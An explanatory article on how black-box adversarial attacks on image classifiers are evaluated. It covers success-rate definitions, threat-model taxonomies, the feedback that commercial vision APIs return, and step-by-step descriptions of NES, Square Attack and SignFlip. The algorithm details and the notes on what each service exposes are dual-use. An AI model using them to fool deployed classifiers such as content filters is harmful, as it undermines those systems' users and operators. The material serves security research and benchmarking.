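# Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Image Classifiers

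## What is a black-box attack, and what does its success rate measure?

A black-box adversarial attack makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer without access to the model's parameters. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. The attacker changes the picture enough to change the classifier's answer, but so slightly that a person still recognises the same object. Researchers demonstrated this weakness in neural networks for images in 2013. In *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) write that some authors trace the field to tricks used against e-mail spam filters in 2004.

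Black-box attacks matter in practice because companies often let outsiders use a model online while keeping its parameters private. A paper that proposes a new attack normally reports its success rate, often with the number of queries it needed, and claims progress if these results are better than those of older attacks. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 such attacks in *SoK* and found that they rest on very different assumptions about what the attacker knows, and that some attacks claimed to be better than others are not when compared under the same assumptions.

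### The adversarial image

Write x for the original image, y for its true label and f(x) for the label that the classifier assigns. An adversarial image is x + δ, where the perturbation δ is a grid of small numbers, one for each colour value in the picture. The attacker must keep the size of δ within a perturbation budget ε:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The subscript p indicates which norm measures the size of the change. Researchers most often use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 allows each value to change by at most 16 in either direction. The ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so it allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest barely change. Under either norm, the budget is a proxy for whether a person would mind the difference, and evaluations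 assume that the true label of x + δ is still y.

Budgets differ between papers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses 16/255, which it describes as common practice. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses 4/255, the budget of a public leaderboard for attack-resistant models. The first budget lets an attack change each pixel value by up to four times as much as the second.

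An attack can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives the perturbed image any label other than the correct one, so that f(x + δ) ≠ y. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) includes an example in which ResNet-50, a widely used network, labelled a photograph of an arctic wolf correctly but labelled the perturbed version "shower curtain" with high probability. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t beforehand and succeeds only if f(x + δ) = t. If the target had been "school bus", the "shower curtain" label would have counted as a failure. The standard version of ImageNet, the usual collection of test photographs, has 1,000 classes, so an untargeted attack has 999 acceptable outcomes and a targeted attack has one.

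### White-box access and three ways around its absence

A white-box attacker has the complete model and can compute its gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each colour value to increase the model's error. A black-box attacker does not have the target model's gradient. Published attacks make up for this in three ways.

A transfer attack borrows the gradient of another model. The attacker builds the adversarial image on a surrogate model, a classifier that the attacker holds locally, and then sends the finished image to the target without having queried it before. The method works to the extent that different networks trained for the same task share weaknesses. Most transfer attacks elaborate on one basic step, the iterative gradient-sign step:

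x(t+1) = clip( x(t) + α · sign( ∇L( f′(x(t)), y ) ) )

Here f′ is the surrogate and x(0) is the original image. The loss L grows as the surrogate's score for the true label y falls, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the sign of each value in the gradient, so every colour value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step size α. The clip function then keeps each colour value within ε of the original. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label t and subtracts the step to reduce the loss for t.

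With the settings of Wang and colleagues, α is 1.6/255 and an untargeted attack runs for 10 iterations. A colour value of 120 whose slope stays positive becomes 121.6, then 123.2, and arrives at 136 on the tenth step, exactly at the edge of the 16-step budget. For targeted attacks they allow 300 iterations, during which the clipping keeps the image inside the budget while the search continues. (An image file cannot store 121.6. Several studies nevertheless test the unrounded numbers, and Wang and colleagues recommend saving the image in a standard format first.)

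An iteration is one application of this step. It runs on the attacker's own hardware and sends nothing to the target. The amount of computation per iteration varies between attacks, because some average the gradient over many altered copies of the image in each iteration.

How well the attack transfers depends heavily on the target model. Wang and colleagues ran the basic step on ResNet-50 with 1,000 images. The resulting images fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time. They fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network similar to ResNet-50, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, a transformer, 7.5% of the time. The paper's table also gives an average of 27.7% over 13 models and defences, but this includes the white-box result on ResNet-50. Without it, the average is 21.7%.

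A query-based attack learns from the target instead. A query is one image sent to the target and one answer received. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, describes the common procedure as a loop in which the attacker queries the target, computes a new change from the answer, checks whether the change is acceptable, and repeats until the attack succeeds or the queries run out. If the answer includes scores, the attacker starts from the original image and looks for changes that push the true label's score below another's. One way is to add a small random pattern, measure how much the score moves, and combine many such measurements into an estimate of the gradient. Measuring each colour value separately would be accurate enough but impractical, because an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a single step would take more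 than 150,000 queries. Another way is to try random changes and keep any that help, without estimating the gradient. If the target returns only a label, the attacker typically starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and moves it towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong.

Hybrid attacks use both surrogates and queries. In some, the attacker uses a surrogate to find a promising starting image or a set of directions worth trying, which reduces the number of queries needed. In others, the attacker uses the target's outputs to retrain the surrogates, or to decide how much weight to give each one, so that later images transfer better.

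### The attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested images on which the attack reaches its goal within its limits. For N images,

ASR = (1/N) · Σ 1[attack succeeds on image i]

where the bracket counts 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The formula leaves open which images make up the N, and what a success is.

For untargeted attacks, Wang and colleagues and *XSub* (2024) calculate the success rate as the share of all tested images whose predicted label after the attack differs from the true label. Mahmood and Rathbun include only the images that the target model classified correctly before the attack, as does *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of radar images. Djilani and colleagues count an attack as successful when it changes the model's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

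A hypothetical example shows how much the results of these rules can differ. Suppose a target correctly classifies 800 of 1,000 clean images, and the attack turns 400 of those 800 into errors. Of the 200 images the target already misclassified, the attack accidentally moves 20 to the correct label, moves 40 to a different wrong label, and leaves the labels of the other 140 unchanged.

| Rule for untargeted success | Count | ASR | ASR if the attacker changes nothing |
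|---|---|---|---|
| Label differs from the true label, all images | 580 of 1,000 | 58% | 20% |
| Label differs from the true label, only images classified correctly before | 400 of 800 | 50% | 0% |
| Label differs from the first prediction, all images | 460 of 1,000 | 46% | 0% |

Most of the problem is visible in the last column. The first rule counts the target's ordinary mistakes as successes of the attack. If the target misclassifies a share e of the clean images and still misclassifies them after the attack, the first rate equals e plus (1 − e) times the second. The two rates are nearly equal for an accurate target. The difference can be large for robust targets, because training them to resist adversarial images often reduces their accuracy on clean images somewhat.

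In Wang and colleagues' results, for example, a target trained with adversarial images probably misclassifies many of the 1,000 images without any attack. Two untargeted attacks that score 36.5% and 87.8% on VGG-16 score 39.7% and 42.9% on this target, and a crude one-step attack scores 40.0%. Nearly all the targeted attacks score 0.3% or less on it. Misclassifications without an attack would give all untargeted attacks a similar minimum success rate but barely affect targeted rates, because a wrong label is rarely the one the attacker chose. Wang and colleagues do not draw this inference, which could be checked against the target's error rate on the unperturbed images.

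Djilani and colleagues chose their rule because of this dependence on ordinary accuracy. Defence research usually reports robust accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, which also falls when the model is less accurate on unperturbed images. They note that their ASR equals one minus robust accuracy for a model with 100% test accuracy. In the made-up case, only 400 images were classified correctly at first and withstood the attack, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. One minus robust accuracy is therefore at least 60%, while their ASR is 46%.

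If the evaluator tests only images that the target labels correctly, the true label and the first prediction are the same, so it doesn't matter which one is used to define success. Suya and colleagues observe that the evaluations they surveyed implicitly do this. Not every paper does, so a reader comparing two success rates has to look up how each was calculated.

The limits on an attack matter as much as the images. Mahmood and Rathbun sort published success rates by three conditions: whether a success requires a wrong label, whether it must come within a fixed query budget, and whether the image must stay within ε. By their classification, only two of the 20 attacks they cover meet all three. Their main example compares two untargeted attacks on Inception-v3. The Square Attack, a random search that uses scores, reached 92.2%, while ZO-ADMM reached 100% in their text and 98% in their table.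 Only the Square Attack had to stay within a fixed ε. An attack that can alter the image as much as necessary has an easier job, so the two rates don't show which method would do better under a common limit.

### Two attacks with the same rate

Two very different attacks can have the same success rate, even with the same images, rule and ε. For example, two hypothetical untargeted attacks might be run on the same 1,000 correctly classified images.

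| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Query-based | Hybrid |
| ASR | 90% | 90% |
| Average queries per image | 2,000 | 100 |
| Local runtime per image | 1 second | 90 seconds |
| Models and data required | None | Four surrogates trained on data similar to the target's |

For the whole set, attack A sends two million queries and attack B sends 100,000. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) gives the price of Google's image-recognition service at that time as $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so A would cost $3,000 and B would cost $150. But B needs 25 hours of local runtime (the time the attacker's own hardware spends on the attack), while A needs about 17 minutes. An attacker with only one hour can process just 40 images with B. An attacker who has no suitable surrogates, and no data to train them, cannot run B at all.

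Some papers average the number of queries over successful images only, which makes an attack that rarely succeeds look more efficient than it is. If an attack succeeds on the easiest tenth of the images after 50 queries each and stops after 10,000 queries on each of the others, its average is 50 over the successes and 9,005 over all images. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* reports both averages for this reason, along with a curve of success rate against number of queries.

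In one experiment by Suya and colleagues, the Square Attack and a hybrid version of it both reached a 100% success rate, but the Square Attack used 2,317 queries on average and the hybrid used 117. The hybrid first tried images built on four surrogate models and used queries only on those that failed to transfer. Only an attacker who has such surrogates can get this reduction of about 95%.

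## Which threat models are there, and which do real services match?

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, can access and wants to achieve. Success rates for two attacks are comparable only if their threat models are similar. Suya and colleagues describe their survey as the first to organise black-box attacks by threat model.

They searched the main conferences on security, machine learning and computer vision from 2014 to 2023 for the words "transfer", "attack", "black-box" and "query". They also checked the work that these papers cite and the work that cites them, including preprints. Of the 164 attacks they found, 102 had appeared at major security and machine-learning conferences.

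### The four axes

Suya and colleagues sort the attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, how much data the attacker has, and how closely that data resembles the target's training data.

An attacker has interactive access if they can query the target and learn from the answers before sending the final image. Someone who sends malware to a victim usually has no such access, because they never see the output of the victim's malware detector. At the other extreme, an attacker who owns the computer on which the model runs can query it as often as they like, even if the parameters stay encrypted in a protected part of the processor. Attackers can also query online services, but prices, rate limits and the wish to avoid suspicion may restrict how many queries they send.

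The target can give an attacker three levels of feedback. With hard-label feedback, the target returns only the predicted label, as when a face-recognition app reports a match or no match. With top-k feedback, it returns the scores of the k most likely classes, where k is at least 1 and smaller than the number of classes. Even k = 1 gives more information than a hard label, because the attacker can see the top label's score rise or fall. With full-score feedback, the target returns the scores of all classes.

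The attacker's auxiliary data can overlap with the target's training data completely, partially or not at all, and the overlap can be in the images, the labels or both. Two collections of dog photographs overlap in their images even if one is labelled by breed and the other by coat colour. Suya and colleagues compare the distributions that the images come from, so new photographs from the same source count as complete overlap even if no photograph appears in both sets.

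The attacker has either enough data to train a model that helps the attack or too little, which includes having none.

Pretrained models complicate the last two axes. An attacker can download an image classifier that someone else has trained and benefit from its training data without having any of the images. Suya and colleagues therefore treat the availability of pretrained models as an additional sub-axis. If an attack uses only a pretrained model, they set the quantity of the attacker's data to zero and judge the overlap by the data used to train that model.

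### Crowded and empty cells

Feedback matters only to an attacker who can query, so the access and feedback axes together give four columns. Three degrees of overlap and two quantities of data give six rows. The table below condenses the resulting 24-cell grid. Each number is how many works Suya and colleagues cite in that cell, and some works appear in more than one cell.

| Attacker's data | No queries | Hard-label | Top-k | Full-score |
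|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, insufficient | 14 | 22 | 1 | 27 |
| No overlap, sufficient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial overlap, insufficient | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial overlap, sufficient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete overlap, insufficient | 60 | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| Complete overlap, sufficient | 16 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Twelve of the 24 cells are empty. The most crowded cell has 60 works, nearly all of them transfer attacks that use surrogates pretrained on the same kind of data as the target. That cell and the one below it contain 71 of the roughly 160 different works in the table. Researchers probably favor these settings partly because public image classifiers are easy to find and many share a training set. Suya and colleagues warn that attackers may not find such models in other fields, especially where security is critical.

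No attack in the survey assumes that the attacker has plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's data. This situation is ordinary. For example, someone who wants to fool a medical image classifier can easily get ImageNet but not the hospital's scans. Only one work in the survey assumes top-k feedback, although Suya and colleagues consider it the kind a deployed service is most likely to give.

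An empty cell means that no attack in the survey was designed to exploit exactly those resources, but a target of that kind may still be vulnerable. An attacker can always ignore information, so a hard-label attack also works on a service that returns scores. More generally, an attack from one cell can be used in any other cell where the attacker has at least as much on every axis, provided they also have any pretrained model it needs. It is hard to predict how much an attack designed for an empty cell would gain. When Suya and colleagues adapted a strong full-score attack to top-k feedback, for example, it mostly did worse than an existing hard-label attack.

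### Two attacks placed in the table

Suppose an attacker downloads a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and runs an iterative gradient-sign attack on it to fool a different ImageNet classifier. The attacker sends no queries before the final image, so the attack belongs in the first column and the feedback axis does not apply. The attacker has no training images of their own, so the attack falls in one of the "insufficient" rows for data quantity. Both networks were trained on the same dataset, so the overlap is complete. The attack therefore goes in the cell with 60 works.

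If the same attacker uses the same program against a classifier of X-ray images, the attack moves to the "no overlap" row. Each cell therefore describes an attack together with its target, and a success rate measured in one row is not evidence of the success rate in another.

The one work in the top-k column is by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. Their attack has to deal with a basic difficulty of targeted attacks under top-k feedback: the label that the attacker wants usually isn't among the top k for the original image, so its score is invisible. They solve this by starting from the other end. To make a photograph of skiers register as "dog", the attacker begins with a photograph of a dog, for which the target does return a score for "dog". The attack then alternates between two operations:

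1. It moves the picture closer to the skiers, by limiting how far each colour value may be from the original photograph, and tightens this limit only as far as "dog" stays in the top k.
2. It changes the picture within the current limit to raise the score for "dog".

It stops when the picture is within ε of the skiers and "dog" is the top label. The second operation needs a gradient, which the attack estimates from queries with a method called natural evolution strategies (NES):

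g ≈ (1 / σn) · Σ δᵢ · F(x + σδᵢ)

Here F is the target's score for the desired label, each δᵢ is a pattern of random noise, σ is a small number that scales the noise, and n is the number of queries. Patterns that raise the score get more weight in the sum than patterns that lower it, so the sum points roughly in the direction that increases the score. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate and drew the noise in pairs of opposite sign to make the estimate less erratic.

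This attack sends queries and learns from the answers, so it has interactive access. It needs the scores of the top k classes, so it belongs in the top-k column. It uses no surrogate and no training data, so it belongs in the row for no overlap and insufficient data. That row slightly understates the data required, because the attacker needs one picture that the target already assigns to the desired class.

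### The three settings of Ilyas and colleagues

The attack belongs to an earlier classification with fewer threat models. Ilyas and colleagues observed that earlier work usually let the attacker see every class's score and make unlimited queries, and they defined three restrictions they considered closer to real systems.

In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees all scores but can send only a limited number of queries. One example is Clarifai's detector of explicit images, which once cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees only the scores of the top k classes, as with Google Cloud Vision. These scores may be confidence values that do not add up to one. In the label-only setting, the attacker sees no scores, only a list of k labels in order of likelihood. One example is Google Photos, which adds labels to users'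 pictures.

In the label-only setting, the attack receives no score, so it constructs a substitute. It adds random noise to the current image many times (50 in the reported tests), records how high the desired label ranks in each answer, and averages the results. An image that keeps the desired label under many small disturbances probably lies well inside that class, so the average rises and falls roughly as a score would.

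The tests of all three attacks used Inception-v3, a randomly chosen target label for each image, and an ε of 0.05. In the partial-information and label-only tests, k was 1.

| Setting | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Partial-information | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label-only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

The success rates are similar, but the median cost per image differs by a factor of more than 200. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, it is about $28 in the query-limited setting, $119 with partial information and $6,480 with labels only. Even the query-limited setting has a loose limit. Ilyas and colleagues allowed up to one million queries per image, which few real attackers could reach. An attacker with a budget of 10,000 queries would have succeeded on fewer than half of the images.

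The three settings occupy only one row of the later taxonomy, because all of them assume interactive access and an attacker without data or surrogates. The partial-information setting matches the top-k column, and the label-only setting with k = 1 matches the hard-label column. The other two cases have no separate cell. The query-limited setting gives the same feedback as the full-score column but adds a query budget, and Suya and colleagues do not divide attacks by budget. The label-only setting with k > 1 returns a ranked list of labels without scores, which falls between hard-label and top-k feedback.

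The older scheme better describes a particular service as seen by someone who pays for each query. It doesn't help judge transfer or hybrid attacks, because it leaves out surrogates and data. The 24 cells are better for deciding which existing attacks to compare a new one with.

### Taxonomies by method

Most surveys classify attacks by how they work. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, divide the attacks in their benchmark into decision-based (hard-label), score-based and transfer-based groups, and subdivide each by technique. Suya and colleagues also group attacks by method, separately from their threat models. They classify transfer attacks by whether the attack stabilises the gradient, alters the input image, changes the loss function, improves the surrogate, or trains a second network to produce the adversarial images directly. They divide query-based attacks into those that estimate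 a gradient and those that do not.

This kind of list is useful to people who build attacks, because techniques from different groups can often be combined. Zheng and colleagues designed their software for this. Their transfer attacks follow the same steps (transform the image, calculate the gradient, choose the update direction, apply the update), and a programmer can replace one step with another attack's version and keep the rest.

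It is less useful for deciding which attack is strongest. Zheng and colleagues name MCG as the strongest score-based attack, and elsewhere list it among the score-based attacks that use surrogates. Other attacks in the same category use none, so an attacker without surrogates could not run the top-ranked attack. Suya and colleagues complain more broadly that two earlier surveys, including *Back in Black*, identify the best attacks from published results that other researchers had obtained in incompatible settings.

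Papers define "black-box" differently. Zheng and colleagues point out that another recent survey uses the term only for query-based attacks and treats transfer attacks as a separate family. Papers that claim the best black-box attack can therefore be comparing different sets of attacks.

### Where the categories are imprecise

There is no fixed boundary between insufficient and sufficient data. Suya and colleagues call their description hypothetical and abstract, and suggest that an attacker could set the threshold at the amount needed to train a surrogate whose accuracy is within X% of the target's, but they don't specify X. The same 10,000 images might be plenty for imitating a classifier with ten classes and far too few for one with 1,000. They also found that researchers rarely measure how an attack's performance changes with the amount of data. One paper they cite showed a significant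 loss in performance when data became scarce, but did not report when the attack stopped working.

For convenience, Suya and colleagues put every attack that uses no data in the "no overlap, insufficient" row. They report that the existing hard-label attacks in that row, 22 works in all, use no auxiliary data, so none of these works studies an attacker with mismatched data. Research on querying attackers who have some unrelated images is therefore even scarcer than the twelve zeros suggest.

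Comparisons between attacks in the same cell can also be unfair. The cell with 60 works contains two attacks that train a small surrogate from a few images, alongside dozens that start from large pretrained networks. Suya and colleagues mark this difference inside the cell, and anyone comparing attacks has to account for it.

The difficulty of an attack with top-k feedback also varies widely with the attacker's goal. Zheng and colleagues describe score-based attacks as reducing a margin, which for an untargeted attack is the true label's score minus the highest score of any other label. Until the attack succeeds, the true label ranks first and its nearest rival second, so an untargeted attack that uses only this margin needs only the top two scores. A targeted attack can be much harder with top-k feedback than with full scores, because the score of the desired label is normally missing at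 the start.

The grid omits some practical conditions. The most important is probably the query budget, since an attack that needs 100 queries and one that needs 100,000 can fall in the same cell. Suya and colleagues discuss prices, rate limits and suspicion, but only as circumstances that vary within interactive access. The grid also has no axis for the risk of detection, although a provider that keeps records could notice thousands of nearly identical images from one account. It also leaves out the attacker's knowledge of how the target prepares an image. Laboratory attacks commonly give the classifier an image of exactly the size it expects, while an online service accepts photographs of many sizes and has to convert them. If the service shrinks or recompresses the image, part of a finely tuned perturbation may disappear.

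The taxonomy also assumes that the target model stays the same during the attack. Suya and colleagues say they do not cover models that change, for example because someone has tampered with the training data. Ordinary updates to a commercial service raise a similar problem for long attacks.

### What image-labelling services return

The documentation of three commercial services gives a fairly clear idea of which columns matter in practice.

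Google Cloud Vision gives top-k feedback when it labels a picture. According to Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* reference page, as of June 2026, each label comes with a score between 0 and 1 and a second number for its relevance to the picture. Google Cloud's guide to label detection gives a default of 10 results, which the user can change. The service's separate SafeSearch function checks pictures for adult content, violence and three other properties. For each property, it returns either "unknown" or one of five levels from "very unlikely" to "very likely", with no numerical score. Google Cloud says it uses these coarse levels to keep results stable when it upgrades its models. They also hide most small improvements from an attacker, who sees a change only when the picture crosses from one level to the next. SafeSearch doesn't quite fit any of the three feedback categories, though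 the noise-averaging method for label-only targets could in principle be adapted to it.

Amazon Rekognition returns labels that meet a confidence cut-off instead of a fixed number of labels. AWS's *DetectLabels* documentation (August 2026) gives a default minimum confidence of 55% and a maximum of 1,000 labels. The user can set the minimum from 0 to 100%. By default, the number of labels returned, k, varies from picture to picture, and an attacker who lowers the cut-off may see far more scores than an ordinary customer.

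Clarifai returns the 20 most likely labels by default and up to 200 on request, according to the November 2025 version of its *Prediction Parameters* page. Suya and colleagues cite the limit of 200 as an example of top-k feedback. But the same page describes an option that returns scores for any labels the user names, and a way to download the model's complete list of labels. This option provides considerably more than the usual top-k feedback. An attacker who wants the label "dog" could ask for its score from the first query, however low it ranks, and would not need to start with a picture of a dog. Clarifai may be phasing out the option, since its documentation index of April 2026 lists an older method of requesting predictions as "legacy".

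| Service | What it returns | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision, labels | 10 labels with scores by default | Top-k |
| Google Cloud Vision, SafeSearch | One of five levels for each of five properties | Between hard-label and full-score |
| Amazon Rekognition | Labels with at least 55% confidence by default, at most 1,000 | Top-k, with a variable k |
| Clarifai | 20 labels by default, up to 200, or scores for chosen labels | Top-k or more |

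Labels on these services can overlap, whereas the usual ImageNet experiments treat them as mutually exclusive. In an example from AWS, a picture of a tulip gets the labels "flower", "plant" and "tulip", each with a confidence of 99.0562%. The scores therefore need not add up to 100%, and it is unclear what counts as a successful untargeted attack. An attack might remove "tulip" but leave "flower", or keep all three labels but change which one ranks first.

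The column also depends on how the attacker accesses the model. Someone with their own Rekognition account chooses the cut-off and sees the scores, which is top-k feedback. Someone who uploads pictures to a website that runs the same model sees only what the website displays. That may be just an acceptance or refusal, which is hard-label feedback.

The rows are harder to determine, because outsiders rarely know what data a commercial model was trained on. Suya and colleagues therefore regard "no overlap" as closest to real services, but an attacker who doesn't know the training data may still have data that overlaps with it. A general labelling service was presumably trained on pictures of dogs, cars and trees, as were the public ImageNet models. Ilyas and colleagues mention an earlier attack in which 18% of the targeted images made on ImageNet models also worked on Clarifai without any queries,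 which suggests that the training data had at least something in common.

An attacker with an account at one of these services and a large public collection of photographs therefore probably best matches the threat model with top-k feedback, sufficient data and partial overlap. The survey listed no attacks for this threat model, but its coverage ends in 2023, so somebody may have designed one since.

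## How does the target's feedback change which attack is strongest?

An attacker who sees scores can tell whether a small change to an image helped, while one who sees only labels learns something only when the label switches, which most small changes don't cause. The two need different search methods, so the strongest attack for one is often unusable by the other.

Feedback matters most for targeted attacks, because a short top-k list usually omits the score the attacker wants to raise. Most untargeted full-score attacks need only the true label's score, so they work unchanged with top-k feedback, as Suya and colleagues point out.

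### Estimating a gradient from scores

The NES method of Ilyas and colleagues estimates the gradient from noise patterns in pairs of opposite sign. Its formula is easier to interpret with each pair written together:

g = (1 / 2mσ) · Σ uᵢ · [ F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ) ]

Here m is the number of pairs, uᵢ is a noise pattern, and σ and F are defined as before. Suppose adding a pattern gives a score of 0.103 for "dog" and subtracting it gives 0.098. The difference is positive, so the pattern has a positive weight in the sum. If the scores were swapped, the weight would be negative, and if they were equal, it would be zero.

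The method works because, for small σ, the difference in brackets is about 2σ times the slope of F along uᵢ. The average weights each pattern in proportion to that slope, and with enough patterns it approaches the true gradient. The attacker then takes an ordinary gradient-sign step with the estimate and draws new noise patterns.

With 50 queries per estimate, m is only 25. Inception-v3 takes 299 by 299 pixel images with 268,203 colour values, so 25 patterns cover very few of the possible directions. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, compared with 1 for a perfect estimate. Each step therefore makes little progress, and the attack needs hundreds of steps. The median of 11,550 queries that Ilyas and colleagues measured with full scores corresponds to 231 steps. They still describe NES as two to three orders of magnitude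 more efficient than earlier gradient estimates, such as those made one pixel at a time.

### Random search with scores

In *Square Attack* (2019), Andriushchenko and colleagues proposed an attack that doesn't estimate gradients. It changes one square patch of the image at random and keeps the change if the scores improve. The untargeted version, as described in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), tries to reduce the margin, which is the true label's score minus the highest score of any other label. The margin is positive while the classifier is right and negative once the attack has succeeded.

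In each iteration, the attack puts a square at a random position, draws new changes for the pixels inside, and sends the resulting image. The square starts large and shrinks on a schedule. The attack keeps the new patch if L falls from 0.60 to 0.55, but goes back to the previous image if L rises to 0.62. According to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), the attack uses the whole perturbation budget at every step. With a budget of 16/255, a colour value of 120 typically becomes either 104 or 136.

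Each attempt in Square Attack uses one query, so a budget of 10,000 queries allows almost 10,000 attempts, compared with 200 steps of NES. The square shape also suits convolutional networks, which process neighbouring pixels together. Because the attack never uses the local gradient, it still works on defences that only make the gradient uninformative.

Suya and colleagues consider efficient random search, including Square Attack, the state of the art when the target returns full scores and ε is fixed. They add that gradient estimation tends to do better when the goal is the smallest possible perturbation. Two papers could therefore rank the same attacks in opposite orders if one counts successes within a fixed ε and the other reports the average perturbation size.

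### Sign flipping with labels alone

SignFlip is a hard-label attack for the ℓ∞ norm. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip*, describe a targeted version that begins with any image the target already assigns to the desired class. The attack first uses a binary search to move this image as close to the original as it can without losing the label. If s is the largest remaining difference in any colour value, the attack then repeats two operations:

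1. It adds or subtracts a small amount α at random at every colour value and clips the result so that no difference from the original exceeds s − α. It sends the image and keeps it if the desired label is still there.
2. It picks about 0.1% of the colour values at random and reverses the sign of the change in each. For example, a value that was 20 above the original is now 20 below it. It sends this image too and keeps it on the same condition.

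The attack stops when s is no larger than ε. Each round takes two queries, so 10,000 queries allow about 5,000 rounds. The amount α starts at roughly 1/255. Every ten rounds, the attack raises α if more than 70% of recent shrinking attempts succeeded and lowers it if fewer than 30% did. It adjusts the share of flipped signs by the same rule. For large images, it can choose the flips on a coarser grid and enlarge the pattern, which reduces the number of independent choices.

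Chen and colleagues looked at the hidden scores to find out why the second operation helps. They ran the attack on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, with 100 ImageNet images. Successful shrinking attempts always lowered the score of the desired label and raised that of the original label, so shrinking alone would soon have stopped working. Flipping signs leaves s unchanged and sometimes moves the scores back in the attacker's favour. About 49% of shrinking attempts and 24% of flips kept the desired label.

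They chose to flip signs because strong ℓ∞ perturbations often change every colour value by the full allowed amount, so only the sign of each change is left to decide. In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, random perturbations that changed every value by the full amount caused errors in 43.0% of cases, compared with 18.2% for perturbations drawn from anywhere within the allowed range.

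SignFlip keeps any flip that preserves the desired label, because it cannot detect whether the flip raised or lowered that label's score. Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that, as an attack went on, its signs increasingly matched those of a strong perturbation they built afterwards with white-box access. Djilani and colleagues list the attack's dependence on a good starting image as one of its weaknesses, and warn that random flips may be less efficient than a more directed search.

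### The dominance rule

Because an attacker can always ignore scores, SignFlip works with any kind of feedback, whereas Square Attack has nothing to compare if the target returns only labels. This gives a general rule about baselines. Let S(q) be the highest success rate that any available attack can reach within q queries under a given kind of feedback. For the same images, goal, ε and data,

S_hard(q) ≤ S_top-k(q) ≤ S_full(q)

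A new top-k attack therefore has to beat the best hard-label attack as well as earlier top-k attacks to count as the strongest, whereas a new hard-label attack does not have to beat Square Attack.

The rule compares the best available attacks, so a weak full-score attack can still perform worse than a good hard-label one. It also applies only when the attackers' other resources are equal. A targeted SignFlip attack needs a picture of the desired class, while a targeted attack with full scores can start from the original photograph. If the attacker has scores but no such picture, SignFlip is not a valid baseline.

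An attack can sometimes be adapted to work with less information, but it can then need many more queries. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues has a median query count 54 times that of their top-k attack. This is about what one would expect, since the label-only attack estimates each score from 50 noisy copies of the image. The two medians come from different numbers of images, so the match is only approximate.

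### The top-k experiment

Suya and colleagues tested the middle of this ordering in a preliminary experiment. They used the setup of Ilyas and colleagues, with targeted attacks, a limit of 100,000 queries per image, and k set to 1, so the attacker saw only the top label and its score. They compared the NES top-k attack with SignFlip and with a version of Square Attack they adapted to top-k feedback.

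Under these conditions, the attacker can't see the desired label's score until that label ranks first, so the NES attack starts from an image of the desired class. With k = 1, it must keep that label first at every step while moving the image towards the original. SignFlip does the same but doesn't use the score.

The adapted Square Attack also starts from a random image of the desired class and uses square patches to bring it closer to the original. If the attack shrinks the perturbation too early, the desired label is no longer ranked first. The NES attack waits until its loss is below a fixed threshold before shrinking the perturbation. Suya and colleagues found that a fixed threshold made Square Attack even less effective, so they start the threshold at 1 and halve it whenever ten iterations in a row fail to produce a useful smaller perturbation.

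For example, if the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the desired label's score, a threshold of 1 means that the attack can try to shrink the perturbation once this score exceeds 0.37. After ten failures, the threshold drops to 0.5 and the score must exceed 0.61. After ten more, the threshold is 0.25 and the score must exceed 0.78. Each series of failures thus makes the attack reach a higher score before it gives up some of that score to shrink the perturbation.

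The adapted attack clearly outperformed NES as the number of queries grew, which made it the strongest attack designed for top-k feedback. But SignFlip, which uses less information, beat it over most of the range of query counts. So by the dominance rule, the best known method for an attacker with top-k feedback was still a hard-label attack over most of that range.

Suya and colleagues also report that, within 10,000 queries, the best hard-label attack succeeded on 20% of images, while full-score attacks succeeded on nearly all of them. The near-perfect success rate must come from full-score attacks other than NES, because NES needs a median of more than 10,000 queries. The size of the gap therefore depends on how far attacks in each category have advanced, as well as on the feedback.

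They then report a success rate of "over 30%" for their top-k adaptation, compared with 20% for hard labels. This looks like an improvement of ten percentage points, but the 20% was measured at 10,000 queries, and they do not say how many queries the adaptation took. Their experiment allowed up to 100,000. The adaptation probably took more than 10,000 queries to reach 30%, because otherwise it would have been ahead of SignFlip at that point, and SignFlip led over most of the range.

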